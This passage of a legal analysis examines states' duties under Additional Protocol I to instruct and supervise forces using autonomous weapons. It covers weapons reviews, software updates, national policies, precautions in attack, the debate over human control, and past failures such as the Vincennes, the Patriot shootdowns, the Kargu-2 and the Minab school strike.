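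### Weapons reviews, legal advisers and training

Much of the information for these orders should come from work that other articles of the Protocol require. Article 36 obliges a High Contracting Party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". An autonomous weapon will often be lawful only under certain conditions. For example, it may be lawful against warships on the open sea but not in a busy port. These conditions have little effect if they stay at the defence ministry, so the orders have to include them for the people who use the weapon.

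Article 36 applies only to states that have joined the Protocol. Cherry and Johnson think the duty to review arguably applies to other states too, because customary law already forbids them to use weapons that cannot comply with its basic rules.

Under Article 82, states must make legal advisers available to help commanders apply the treaties and to advise on what instruction the armed forces should receive. For an autonomous weapon, some of this advice has to come early, when engineers and officers draw up the target profile. Article 82 mentions only military commanders, so it does not clearly give a procurement office a right to a lawyer. But if the office cannot make lawful choices without one, Article 80(1) requires the state to provide one. The Australian Department of Defence already requires personnel to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they study, develop or acquire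 AI for a weapon. The lawyers also need technical help, since they can hardly advise on a confidence threshold without knowing how often the weapon mistakes civilian objects for targets at that setting.

Article 83 requires states to include the study of the treaties in military training, in peace as well as war. But an operator who knows the treaties well may still misuse an autonomous weapon if nobody has explained when its sensors fail. Training operators to understand those failures is a necessary measure under Article 80. Directive 3000.09 also requires the weapon's controls to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform itself.

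### When does an update call for a new review?

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define "new". This matters for weapons that run on software, because an update may change what a munition attacks without changing how it looks. Blycha and colleagues argue that retraining or learning in the field should trigger the review duty again, since the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed.

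Repeating the review is right for changes that affect what the weapon does, but it would be excessive for every update. Correcting the battery display, for example, does not alter the weapon's legality. The state should repeat the review if a change could invalidate a finding on which the earlier approval rested. In practice, this means changes to how the weapon selects targets, how reliably it does so, where it can operate or how it breaks off an attack.

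Adding one radar signal to the Harpy's library may not need a new Article 36 review, provided the original review covered the procedure for adding signals and someone confirms that the new signal belongs to a military objective. Lowering the confidence threshold is more serious because the weapon would then accept weaker matches for every signal in the library. Retraining an image recogniser is harder still to assess, because teaching it to recognise one new type of vehicle can unintentionally change how it classifies other objects. The state would have to retest it on the old targets and on the civilian objects that resemble them before it could say whether the earlier legal findings still held.

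A weapon that continues to learn during operations has no fixed version to review. The safest order to give is to switch learning off before activation and treat whatever the weapon has learned as a proposed update.

Legality can also change while the software stays the same. Directive 3000.09 requires officials to watch for changes in the operating environment or design that call for further testing. Article 36 supports a similar approach because the review it requires covers the circumstances of use. If lawyers approved a weapon for use in the desert, they have not determined whether its use in a city would be lawful.

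A slow review may keep a faulty version in service when a better one is ready. The state can reduce this risk by restricting or withdrawing the old version until the review is finished. Article 80 requires necessary measures "without delay", but a review is itself one of those measures if the state needs it to know whether a weapon is lawful.

### National rules in the United States, Britain and Australia

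The United States has the most specific published rules of the three, although Article 80 does not bind it. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before they enter service. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is close to a test for when an update requires a new review, although the senior approval is a policy decision made in addition to the legal review.

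The directive has large exceptions. It does not apply to mines, and some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles do not need the senior approval if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. The Phalanx appears to be one of these weapons. The wording of the directive's definitions determines which weapons go to the senior officials, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating. Outsiders cannot easily check how the approval process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through it.

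On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, and by November Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of whether the department had met it. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked what would offset those risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The order calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct.

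Britain's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which covers all uses from logistics to weapons. It is based on "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context. It does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. The policy does not tell British commanders which targets or areas to exclude, so they need more specific orders for each weapon.

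JSP 936 separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, so parts of it clearly count as instructions under Article 80. But its cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state". Under the policy, teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. This is reasonable for much of the ministry's AI work. For an autonomous weapon, it is acceptable only if the law does not require the missing measure, because Article 80 does not let a state use the weapon first and take the necessary measures afterwards. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026.

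Australia instead emphasises control at each stage of a system's life. Its officials have described its layered controls on weapons as a "system of control", and the policy settings of March 2026 apply a similar approach to all military AI. One identifiable Accountable Officer answers for the system at each stage. Before handing over to the next officer, that officer must record the system's risks, limitations and controls and pass on the record. If this works, a weakness that engineers discover in testing should still be known when the weapon enters service.

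The Australian Department of Defence lists capability managers, sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers. They manage the equipment and may be far away when a lieutenant activates it. All officials remain accountable for their own contributions, but the lieutenant still needs an order for the mission. The settings also leave the question of whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary to legal advice, and they set no threshold for software changes like the one in the US directive.

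Unit-level orders seem to be the least developed part of the system. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, ends with five draft procedures for units because official doctrine does not yet include any.

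## What counts as supervision when nobody approves each strike?

Good written orders alone do not satisfy paragraph 2, because a state must also supervise. A superior can watch a soldier with a rifle and question or correct the decision to shoot. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, nobody makes a separate decision about each strike for a superior to question or correct. Supervisors must therefore oversee something else, which Article 80 does not specify.

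### Three levels of supervision

At the institutional level, a government supervises its armed forces as a whole. It keeps track of which autonomous weapons are in service, inspects the units that use them, collects reports of what the weapons hit, investigates suspected violations and withdraws any weapon that performs badly. This work can take weeks or months, and much of it continues in peacetime.

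At the level of the operation, a commander tracks where each active munition is searching, when its permission to attack ends, and whether new reports have undermined the reasons for launching it. If they have, the commander can recall the munition or stop further launches without seeing a particular target.

During an engagement, an operator watches the weapon select a target and can stop the attack before impact. Lawyers often call this being "on the loop".

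Article 80 clearly covers institutional oversight. It places the duty on states and other parties to the conflict, and its position in the treaty suggests that it concerns how they run their forces. The ICRC's 1973 *Draft additional protocols* already grouped the article with those on legal advisers and on making the treaties known. The duties of individual commanders come later in the final text, in a section on the repression of breaches.

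The article also supports oversight of operations, though less directly. Armed forces carry out orders in operations, so a ministry that studied annual statistics while nobody knew where its weapons were being used would hardly be supervising the execution of its orders. Article 87 supports the same reading, since it obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by the people under them.

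The word "supervise" does not by itself require live oversight of every engagement, especially as the drafters left out the word "immediate", which they used in Article 75. But paragraph 1 of Article 80 can still require it. If attackers cannot take the legally required precautions in a certain kind of operation unless someone is watching, then having someone watch is a "necessary measure". Whether a state must provide live oversight therefore depends mainly on Article 57, which sets out the precautions in attack.

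### Article 57 step by step

Article 57 begins by requiring the parties to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. These operations include movements and manoeuvres with a view to combat as well as attacks, so the duty applies during the hours when a munition circles without finding anything. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites a group of experts who applied the same duty to cyber operations and concluded that it requires awareness of the situation throughout an operation, not only during the preparations.

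Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also verify its targets as far as is feasible. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) concludes that users must switch on every sensor that would improve identification. They may also have to use outside help, such as a drone that first narrows down where enemy forces are. A commander need not send the drone if the risk of losing it outweighs the benefit, or if another operation needs it more. The ICRC adds that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

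The attacker must then choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend autonomous weapons against calls for a ban, consider this the central rule in the controversy. In their view, the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or seriously endangering its operator. The ICRC, on the opposite side of the debate, similarly concludes that an army cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying its weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, if it could feasibly have used a slower one. The rule can also favour an autonomous weapon, for instance when it has better sensors than any available alternative.

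The attacker must also refrain from an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher think software could estimate the harm, since armed forces already do this with data on blast, accuracy and nearby buildings. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the course of the battle. They suggest that a person set a limit in advance, such as one civilian casualty for an attack on an enemy tank during intense fighting. The limit would have to be either very cautious or adjustable. Somebody also has to notice when it is out of date, since destroying a command post gains less when the enemy is already close to defeat.

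Article 57 also requires an effective warning to civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A munition that dives on the first matching radar does not compare targets, so the commander has to do this beforehand, for example by drawing the search area around radars far from houses.

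Finally, the attacker has to call off or suspend the attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This clause is not limited to "those who plan or decide", so it also covers people who only carry out or monitor the attack. The duty of constant care is a good answer to any government that argues nothing can become apparent to a headquarters that is not watching. The ICRC also infers from the duty to cancel that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions on their own. If this is right, a state cannot replace supervision with better orders.

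### After activation, and after the link fails

How long the duty to cancel lasts depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike on a particular object as a separate attack, but holds that all of them begin when the weapon is activated. It compares this to a 1996 treaty on landmines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. On this view, people must be ready to cancel throughout the hours a munition spends searching.

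Other lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it began only when the weapon selected an object, the duty to cancel would cover just the last few seconds, when hardly anyone could act on it. The duty of constant care would still apply to the earlier hours, but it is vaguer. The ICRC's reading is preferable because it gives the duty to cancel some effect for the weapons that search longest.

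The duty is fairly easy to apply when the communications link works. If a headquarters learns that refugees are on a road, it recalls the munitions searching there. Jensen agrees that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, but would let the weapon rely on either outside information or its own sensors. Sensors alone are enough only if they can detect whatever might make the attack unlawful, and they cannot detect a ceasefire, for example.

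When the link fails, nobody can pass on such news, and a munition that searches for hours may strike in circumstances that nobody considered at launch. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that this loss of control is not new. Horowitz and Scharre, two American defence analysts whom Jensen quotes, observe that attackers have been unable to call back their projectiles since the first human threw a rock in anger. But a rock lands within seconds, so circumstances have little time to change.

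Schmitt and Thurnher accept that this difference matters. As time passes after a person last programs the weapon, the risk of a result the commander did not expect grows, and using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. For example, the settings may rest on a study of when civilians are usually in the area, and people change their habits. A commander who expects jamming, or who sends a weapon under water, should assume that the launch is probably the last chance to exercise judgement.

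The simplest safeguard is to make a weapon stop attacking when it loses contact. A 2012 US directive required something similar for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, which were not to select new targets by themselves if communications failed. For autonomous weapons, however, this safeguard would be a serious military disadvantage, because an enemy could disarm them with a jammer. Schmitt and Thurnher list jamming among the main reasons armed forces will want autonomy.

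Article 57 does not seem to require every weapon to stop automatically when it loses contact with its operators. A munition searching for warships in an empty stretch of sea could lawfully continue for a fixed time, because little is likely to change. But if contact is lost over a road that civilians use, the attack should end. The ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if nobody can monitor them and switch them off, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. A Hague convention of 1907 set a precedent by requiring unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

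### Must a person decide at the moment of attack?

Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for how far people must control the use of force. Roff and Moyes, two early proponents, started from the idea that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and added that someone who presses a button whenever a computer suggests it isn't exercising control either. Some supporters count designing the weapon and deciding to launch it as control, while others require someone who can intervene in each engagement. The legal question is whether any version of the standard is already binding.

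Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. If software could one day verify targets and weigh civilian harm better than people do, he argues, insisting on human judgement would leave civilians worse off. He thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if humans can't achieve it. The Pentagon's general counsel took a similar line in 2019, calling human control a useful means of complying with the law but not "an end in itself". Other governments disagreed at the time. Greece and Germany thought the law required some human control over the selection of targets, while Britain preferred safeguards spread across a weapon's whole life. These divisions make it hard to show that a general rule of customary law exists.

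The best evidence for this side comes from ordinary military practice. Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, describes a fighter pilot who has to bomb a target hidden by cloud. The pilot has not gathered the intelligence or assessed whether the strike is lawful. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has checked the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. If this is lawful, and most lawyers think it is, the law cannot require the person who releases the weapon to judge the target at that moment.

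That argument refutes the strictest version of human control, but it does not establish Jensen's conclusion. People have examined the pilot's particular target, even if they did so earlier and elsewhere, whereas nobody has examined the particular target that a Harpy strikes. Jensen is also wrong to count the autonomous weapon among those who execute an attack and so bear responsibility for precautions, because a munition cannot owe a legal duty.

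Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, make a more moderate argument. They agree that applying the law takes subjective judgement and that machines will be unable to supply it for the foreseeable future, but they argue that people still supply it in advance. Someone decides how much doubt or civilian harm is acceptable and programs the weapon's settings to match. The commander then judges whether a weapon with those settings will perform lawfully in this place on this day. That decision must be reasonable, but the law does not require perfection from either people or machines.

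This is closer to the ICRC's position than the tone of the debate suggests. The ICRC also thinks that people must make the legal assessment by the time of activation, and it offers self-neutralising weapons as an alternative, which implies that some weapons may lawfully operate without a live supervisor. The disagreement is mainly about how much a person can reasonably foresee. The ICRC's strongest point is that the legal status of people and many objects depends on context and can change before the strike, so users can foresee the possible strikes only if they tightly limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks.

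Schmitt and Thurnher would answer that a reasonable commander already accepts some uncertainty, and that people in battle also misread the situation. This is a good reply to a demand for certainty, but it is weaker against the limits the ICRC proposes, because narrowing the mission is often feasible and Article 57 already requires feasible precautions.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give a different reason for human control. Both are Israeli law professors, and Shany is a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee. They object to autonomous weapons even assuming that these could follow the rules on attack as well as a person or better. The law of war allows soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described not shooting at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his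 trousers with both hands, though the shot would have been lawful. An autonomous weapon would have fired. For Shany and Shereshevsky, the freedom not to fire is part of the human dignity of the soldier who has it and of the enemy who may be spared. They also fear that such weapons would use all the force the law permits against every lawful target. They therefore want an operator who can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement.

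The example is powerful, but it applies mainly to weapons that attack people, since pity is irrelevant when the target is an incoming missile. Gunners who shell a trench from twenty kilometres away cannot see the people in it either, although they can still decide not to fire. A commander can also program restraint into a weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher expect armed forces to set stricter limits than the law requires, partly because no person will be there to choose not to attack.

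Shany and Shereshevsky concede that no explicit rule in the law of war requires human control. They rely first on the principle of humanity and on the Martens clause, which Article 1 of Protocol I repeats. Under that clause, the principles of humanity continue to protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that treaties now regulate weapons so densely that they leave few cases for the clause to cover. Shany and Shereshevsky also see a practical risk in relying on general principles. In 2009 the ICRC used such principles to argue that attackers must use the least harmful means even against lawful human targets, and important states rejected the idea.

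They find more support in human rights law, which also applies in war. The Human Rights Committee has warned that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life, but its statement does not prohibit them. Lawyers usually give the law of war priority in combat because it is more specific, although Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law may be more specific on a problem that the drafters of the law of war did not foresee.

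They add that the case for human control could give way if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that it would weaken if engineers could build machines that sometimes hold back as people do. Both caveats make sense in a moral argument, but they are hard to square with a strict legal rule that already binds every state.

On balance, existing law requires people to judge whether to launch the weapon, what limits to set and whether to let it continue, but it does not require a person to approve each strike or watch every engagement. A claimant who relies on Article 80 should therefore avoid arguing that live oversight is always compulsory, because it is easier to show that a particular operation could not comply with Article 57 without such oversight.

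### What a clean test record leaves open

A government may reply that its weapon is so reliable that close supervision is unnecessary. Suppose its engineers test a radar-hunting munition 300 times, and it never attacks the wrong object. The true error rate could still be about 1%, because a munition with that error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing all 300 tests. The engineers could therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

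If the armed forces then use the munition in 2,000 engagements, an error rate of 1% would mean about 20 wrong strikes on average. There may be far fewer, but the tests cannot rule out 20. If no test produces a mistake, the highest error rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To lower that limit to one wrong strike in 2,000, the engineers would need about 6,000 tests without a mistake.

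Now suppose reviewers examine one engagement in ten, chosen at random. If there were 20 wrong strikes, they would find two on average. Each wrong strike has a 90% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all 20 escape is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. In that case headquarters would have 200 clean reviews and no reason to suspect anything.

The reviewers would do better to examine every engagement at first. If the error rate is 1%, a full review of the first 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong strike, with 1,700 engagements still to come. Later they can focus on the doubtful cases. If the tenth of engagements with the weakest signal match contained half of the wrong strikes, reviewing that tenth would find ten of the 20. They should still examine some cases at random, because an incorrect entry in the signal library can produce a strong match with a civilian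 radar.

These figures hold only if the tests resemble combat, the results are independent of one another, the error rate stays the same, and testers and reviewers recognise every mistake. Each of these conditions is likely to fail in war.

The share of wrong strikes depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon. A munition might attack 99% of the military radars it detects and 1% of the civilian ones. In an area with 100 of each, it would hit 99 military radars and one civilian radar, so 1% of its strikes would be wrong. In an area with 10 military and 990 civilian radars, it would hit about ten of each, so half of its strikes would be wrong. The share of wrong strikes in the first area is therefore almost no guide to the share in the second.

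Errors also come in clusters. If the library wrongly includes the signal of a common airport radar, every munition that uses the library can make the same mistake, perhaps 20 times in one afternoon. The 300 tests would not have revealed the error if none involved that radar.

The enemy also tries to make the weapon fail. The ICRC regards autonomous weapons as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime because of hacking, false signals, other countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. It is even more sceptical about complex swarms, whose behaviour users could predict only as probabilities. Strikes are also hard to review, because the munition destroys itself in the attack and the wreckage may lie behind enemy lines.

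The law sets no acceptable error rate, and a wrong strike is not automatically unlawful. If crews with ordinary missiles hit the wrong object in 2% of comparable attacks, a munition that does so in 1% might be the better precaution. But a state can make this comparison only if it knows how both weapons perform in actual use, and it cannot learn that from test results.

### A defensible system of supervision

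Article 80 lets each state choose its own method of supervision. In a defensible system, the government would decide before the weapon enters service what kinds of mistake, and how many, would lead it to suspend the weapon. It would also name the official who can order the suspension. If it waits until a war has begun, it will be under pressure to keep using a useful weapon.

During an operation, each active weapon should have one responsible commander, who should know its area, settings and finishing time. Intelligence staff need a direct line to that commander, which was missing in the bus example. The state should also limit how many weapons one person oversees, because a commander with 200 munitions in the air may have the authority to recall all of them but lack the time to work out which ones to recall.

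The state should provide live oversight where the facts may change in ways the weapon cannot detect, especially near civilians and on long missions. An operator with a veto must have enough time and information to use it, and past accidents with automated air defences show that operators can easily lack both. If the communications link is likely to fail, the commander should narrow the mission until it would be lawful without a supervisor, or use another weapon.

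After the strikes, people from outside the unit should examine what the weapon hit. They would review every early engagement, then a random sample and the doubtful cases, and return to full review after a major software update or a move to a different environment. They should also use outside evidence, such as hospital records and residents' complaints, because the weapon's own data may repeat its mistake. For example, if its software classified a civilian radar as military, the log will record a successful attack.

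The reviewers' findings must have consequences. Dickinson, an American law professor whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative inquiries, which can lead to penalties for individuals or changes to the organisation without proof of the criminal intent that a court would require. Speed matters even more than penalties when the fault is in software that many units share. If reviewers discover that a munition has struck a civilian airport's radar, the headquarters should be able to stop all units, that same day, from using the munition's signal library.

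## What have past failures shown about human supervision of automated weapons?

Armed forces have supervised fast, highly automated weapons for decades, and some failures have led to official inquiries. Four cases bear most directly on the duty to instruct and supervise. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, US Patriot missile batteries hit two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Kargu-2 drones may have attacked fighters in Libya in 2020, and US missiles struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

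Most of these cases did not involve an autonomous weapon. The captain of the Vincennes chose the target and ordered the launch. At Minab, US forces fired cruise missiles at a fixed location, and people reportedly made the decision. A Patriot crew launched the missile that hit a British Tornado after software had classified the aircraft as a threat. The battery that hit a US Navy F/A-18 may have fired without a specific human command. Nobody has established whether a drone used in Libya selected its own target. The cases are still useful evidence because people had to decide how far to trust a machine, a colleague's report or a database.

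### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis radar and weapon-control system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The system could track an aircraft but not determine its type, so the crew had to make that judgement.

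The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision, and had less than a minute left once the aircraft came within about ten miles. He was also directing the fight against the gunboats, with one gun out of action. He had obtained permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter.

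Two mistakes shaped what Captain Rogers heard. An operator picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so it could keep sending signals to the area around the airfield until someone adjusted it by hand. The code never reappeared, but the aircraft stayed labelled as an F-14. Later, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the petty officer's own display showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the same figures on a console directly in front, but passed on the report without looking at them. Medical experts suggested that people under stress may reject data that contradict their expectations.

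The crew made the mistake while the machine was correct, so more human control alone would not have prevented the disaster. The crew needed someone to compare the spoken reports with the display. Rogers had moved the best air-defence officer to a nearby seat, and a less experienced officer had taken over the post. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought this had removed a check on the information reaching the captain.

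Crist also thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He thought an aircraft at the airliner's true height of more than 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that the captain would have had to treat any unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft as a threat. If Crowe was right, the airliner might have been shot down even if the crew had read the display correctly.

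The standing orders mattered at least as much as the crew's mistakes. Directives required US forces in the Gulf to label all aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction. Under such a rule, crews presume an airliner is hostile and have only minutes to find out otherwise. Orders for an autonomous weapon must likewise specify what it does about an object it cannot classify. For training, Crist suggested that battle simulations measure how crews perform under overload and stress. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changes the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fires.

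Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard the ship. He held Iran mainly responsible because its gunboats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into the fighting. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying information. Another released copy of the report, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a memorandum in which the defence secretary told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

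Iran sued the United States before the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying mainly on civil aviation treaties. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on the merits. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* puts the payment to the families of the Iranian victims at $62 million. The United States expressed regret but did not accept legal liability. No court decided whether the attack was unlawful or whether the navy's orders and supervision were adequate.

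### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

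The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating a radar-hunting missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

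The ministry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the contributory factors, which refers to the battery's isolation from other units, not to it choosing its own targets. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which would have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

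The classification criteria were a more basic problem. They covered the many radar-hunting missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The error was to approve a target profile without asking whether it suited the place where it would be used. The crew complied with their rules of engagement, so an inspector who checked only whether they had obeyed orders would have found nothing wrong.

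A few days later, on 2 April, another battery hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the battery was in automatic mode, and it then fired without a further command. By his account, the battery was working as an autonomous weapon, and the people in charge activated it without intending to attack.

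The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a mass missile attack, but in Iraq batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights, but US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft, as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The share was this high because harmless objects far outnumbered real targets, as in the earlier radar example.

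Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the failures to problems that began well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the operators' training did not include warnings about it. Over 25 years, new software had turned the operators into supervisors of an automatic system, but the army kept training them in fixed drills and often put inexperienced people in key posts. An army inquiry, which Hawley quotes, concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

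The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted exercises in which crews face confusing situations without warning. These recommendations are sensible, but the Vincennes case shows the risk of relying on operator control alone. A Patriot crew with a veto also needs independent information, such as a link to the wider air picture, and enough practice with false alarms to know when to hesitate. The state's supervisors have to make sure that the people who use the weapon learn of any fault discovered in testing.

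The British summary does not name anyone at fault. In an account of the war, the US Army expressed regret and reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. These published inquiries looked for causes, not breaches of the Geneva Conventions. Protocol I's rules on attack govern violence against the adversary, so hitting an ally by mistake does not in itself breach them. The shootdowns are evidence of weak supervision, and the same weaknesses could have killed airline passengers.

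### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can steer it, or it can steer itself with machine vision. In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel reported a year later that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The panel said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

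The panel described what the weapons were programmed to do, but not whether any particular Kargu-2 attacked without a connection, what it hit or whether it killed anyone (the relevant paragraphs are reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the ICRC's teaching collection). The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) reads the report the same way. Many news outlets nevertheless took the episode as the first time that machines had hunted people on their own. Haftar's units suffered significant casualties, but they were also under attack from artillery and piloted drones, so nobody can say how many people the Kargu-2 killed, if any.

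The manufacturer's statements do not settle the matter. STM had advertised machine-learning software that could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report appeared, the company denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The advertisement may have exaggerated, and the company had an obvious motive for the denial.

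The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) was set up to monitor an arms embargo, not to reconstruct individual attacks. A table in its report lists the Kargu-2 as a weapon that Turkey had transferred in violation of the embargo. The same table includes a Harpy, which attracted far less attention although its ability to select radars for itself is much better documented. The report did not determine how much time an operator had, what orders the operator received or who would answer for an unlawful strike.

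Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst whom Vincent interviewed, explained that outsiders may never find out whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously, because it looks exactly the same under manual control. Wreckage can identify the model, but the mode of attack may be recorded only in the drone's software or at the operator's station.

The order for each mission should therefore state which mode the operator may use, and the report after each activation should record which one the operator used. Otherwise even the state's inspectors could not tell whether the operator made a mistake or the software selected the wrong person. Operators also need training in what the drone will do when the link fails, especially if the targets are retreating fighters, some of whom may surrender or be wounded before the drone arrives.

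### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was near an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval complex. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reports at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

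The United States almost certainly carried out the strike. Shalev notes that it was the only country to use Tomahawks in the war, and that the head of US Central Command acknowledged in May that a Pentagon inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

It is less clear what the attackers believed they were hitting. Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, reported that in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at the school and at a sports facility. For the school, the mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators found that US forces had acted recklessly. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission thought the United States had targeted the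 school building intentionally, and that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the naval complex hit it by accident.

These accounts are compatible if the attackers meant to hit the school building but wrongly believed it was a military one. The mission based its finding on "reasonable grounds," a lower standard than a criminal court would require for a conviction.

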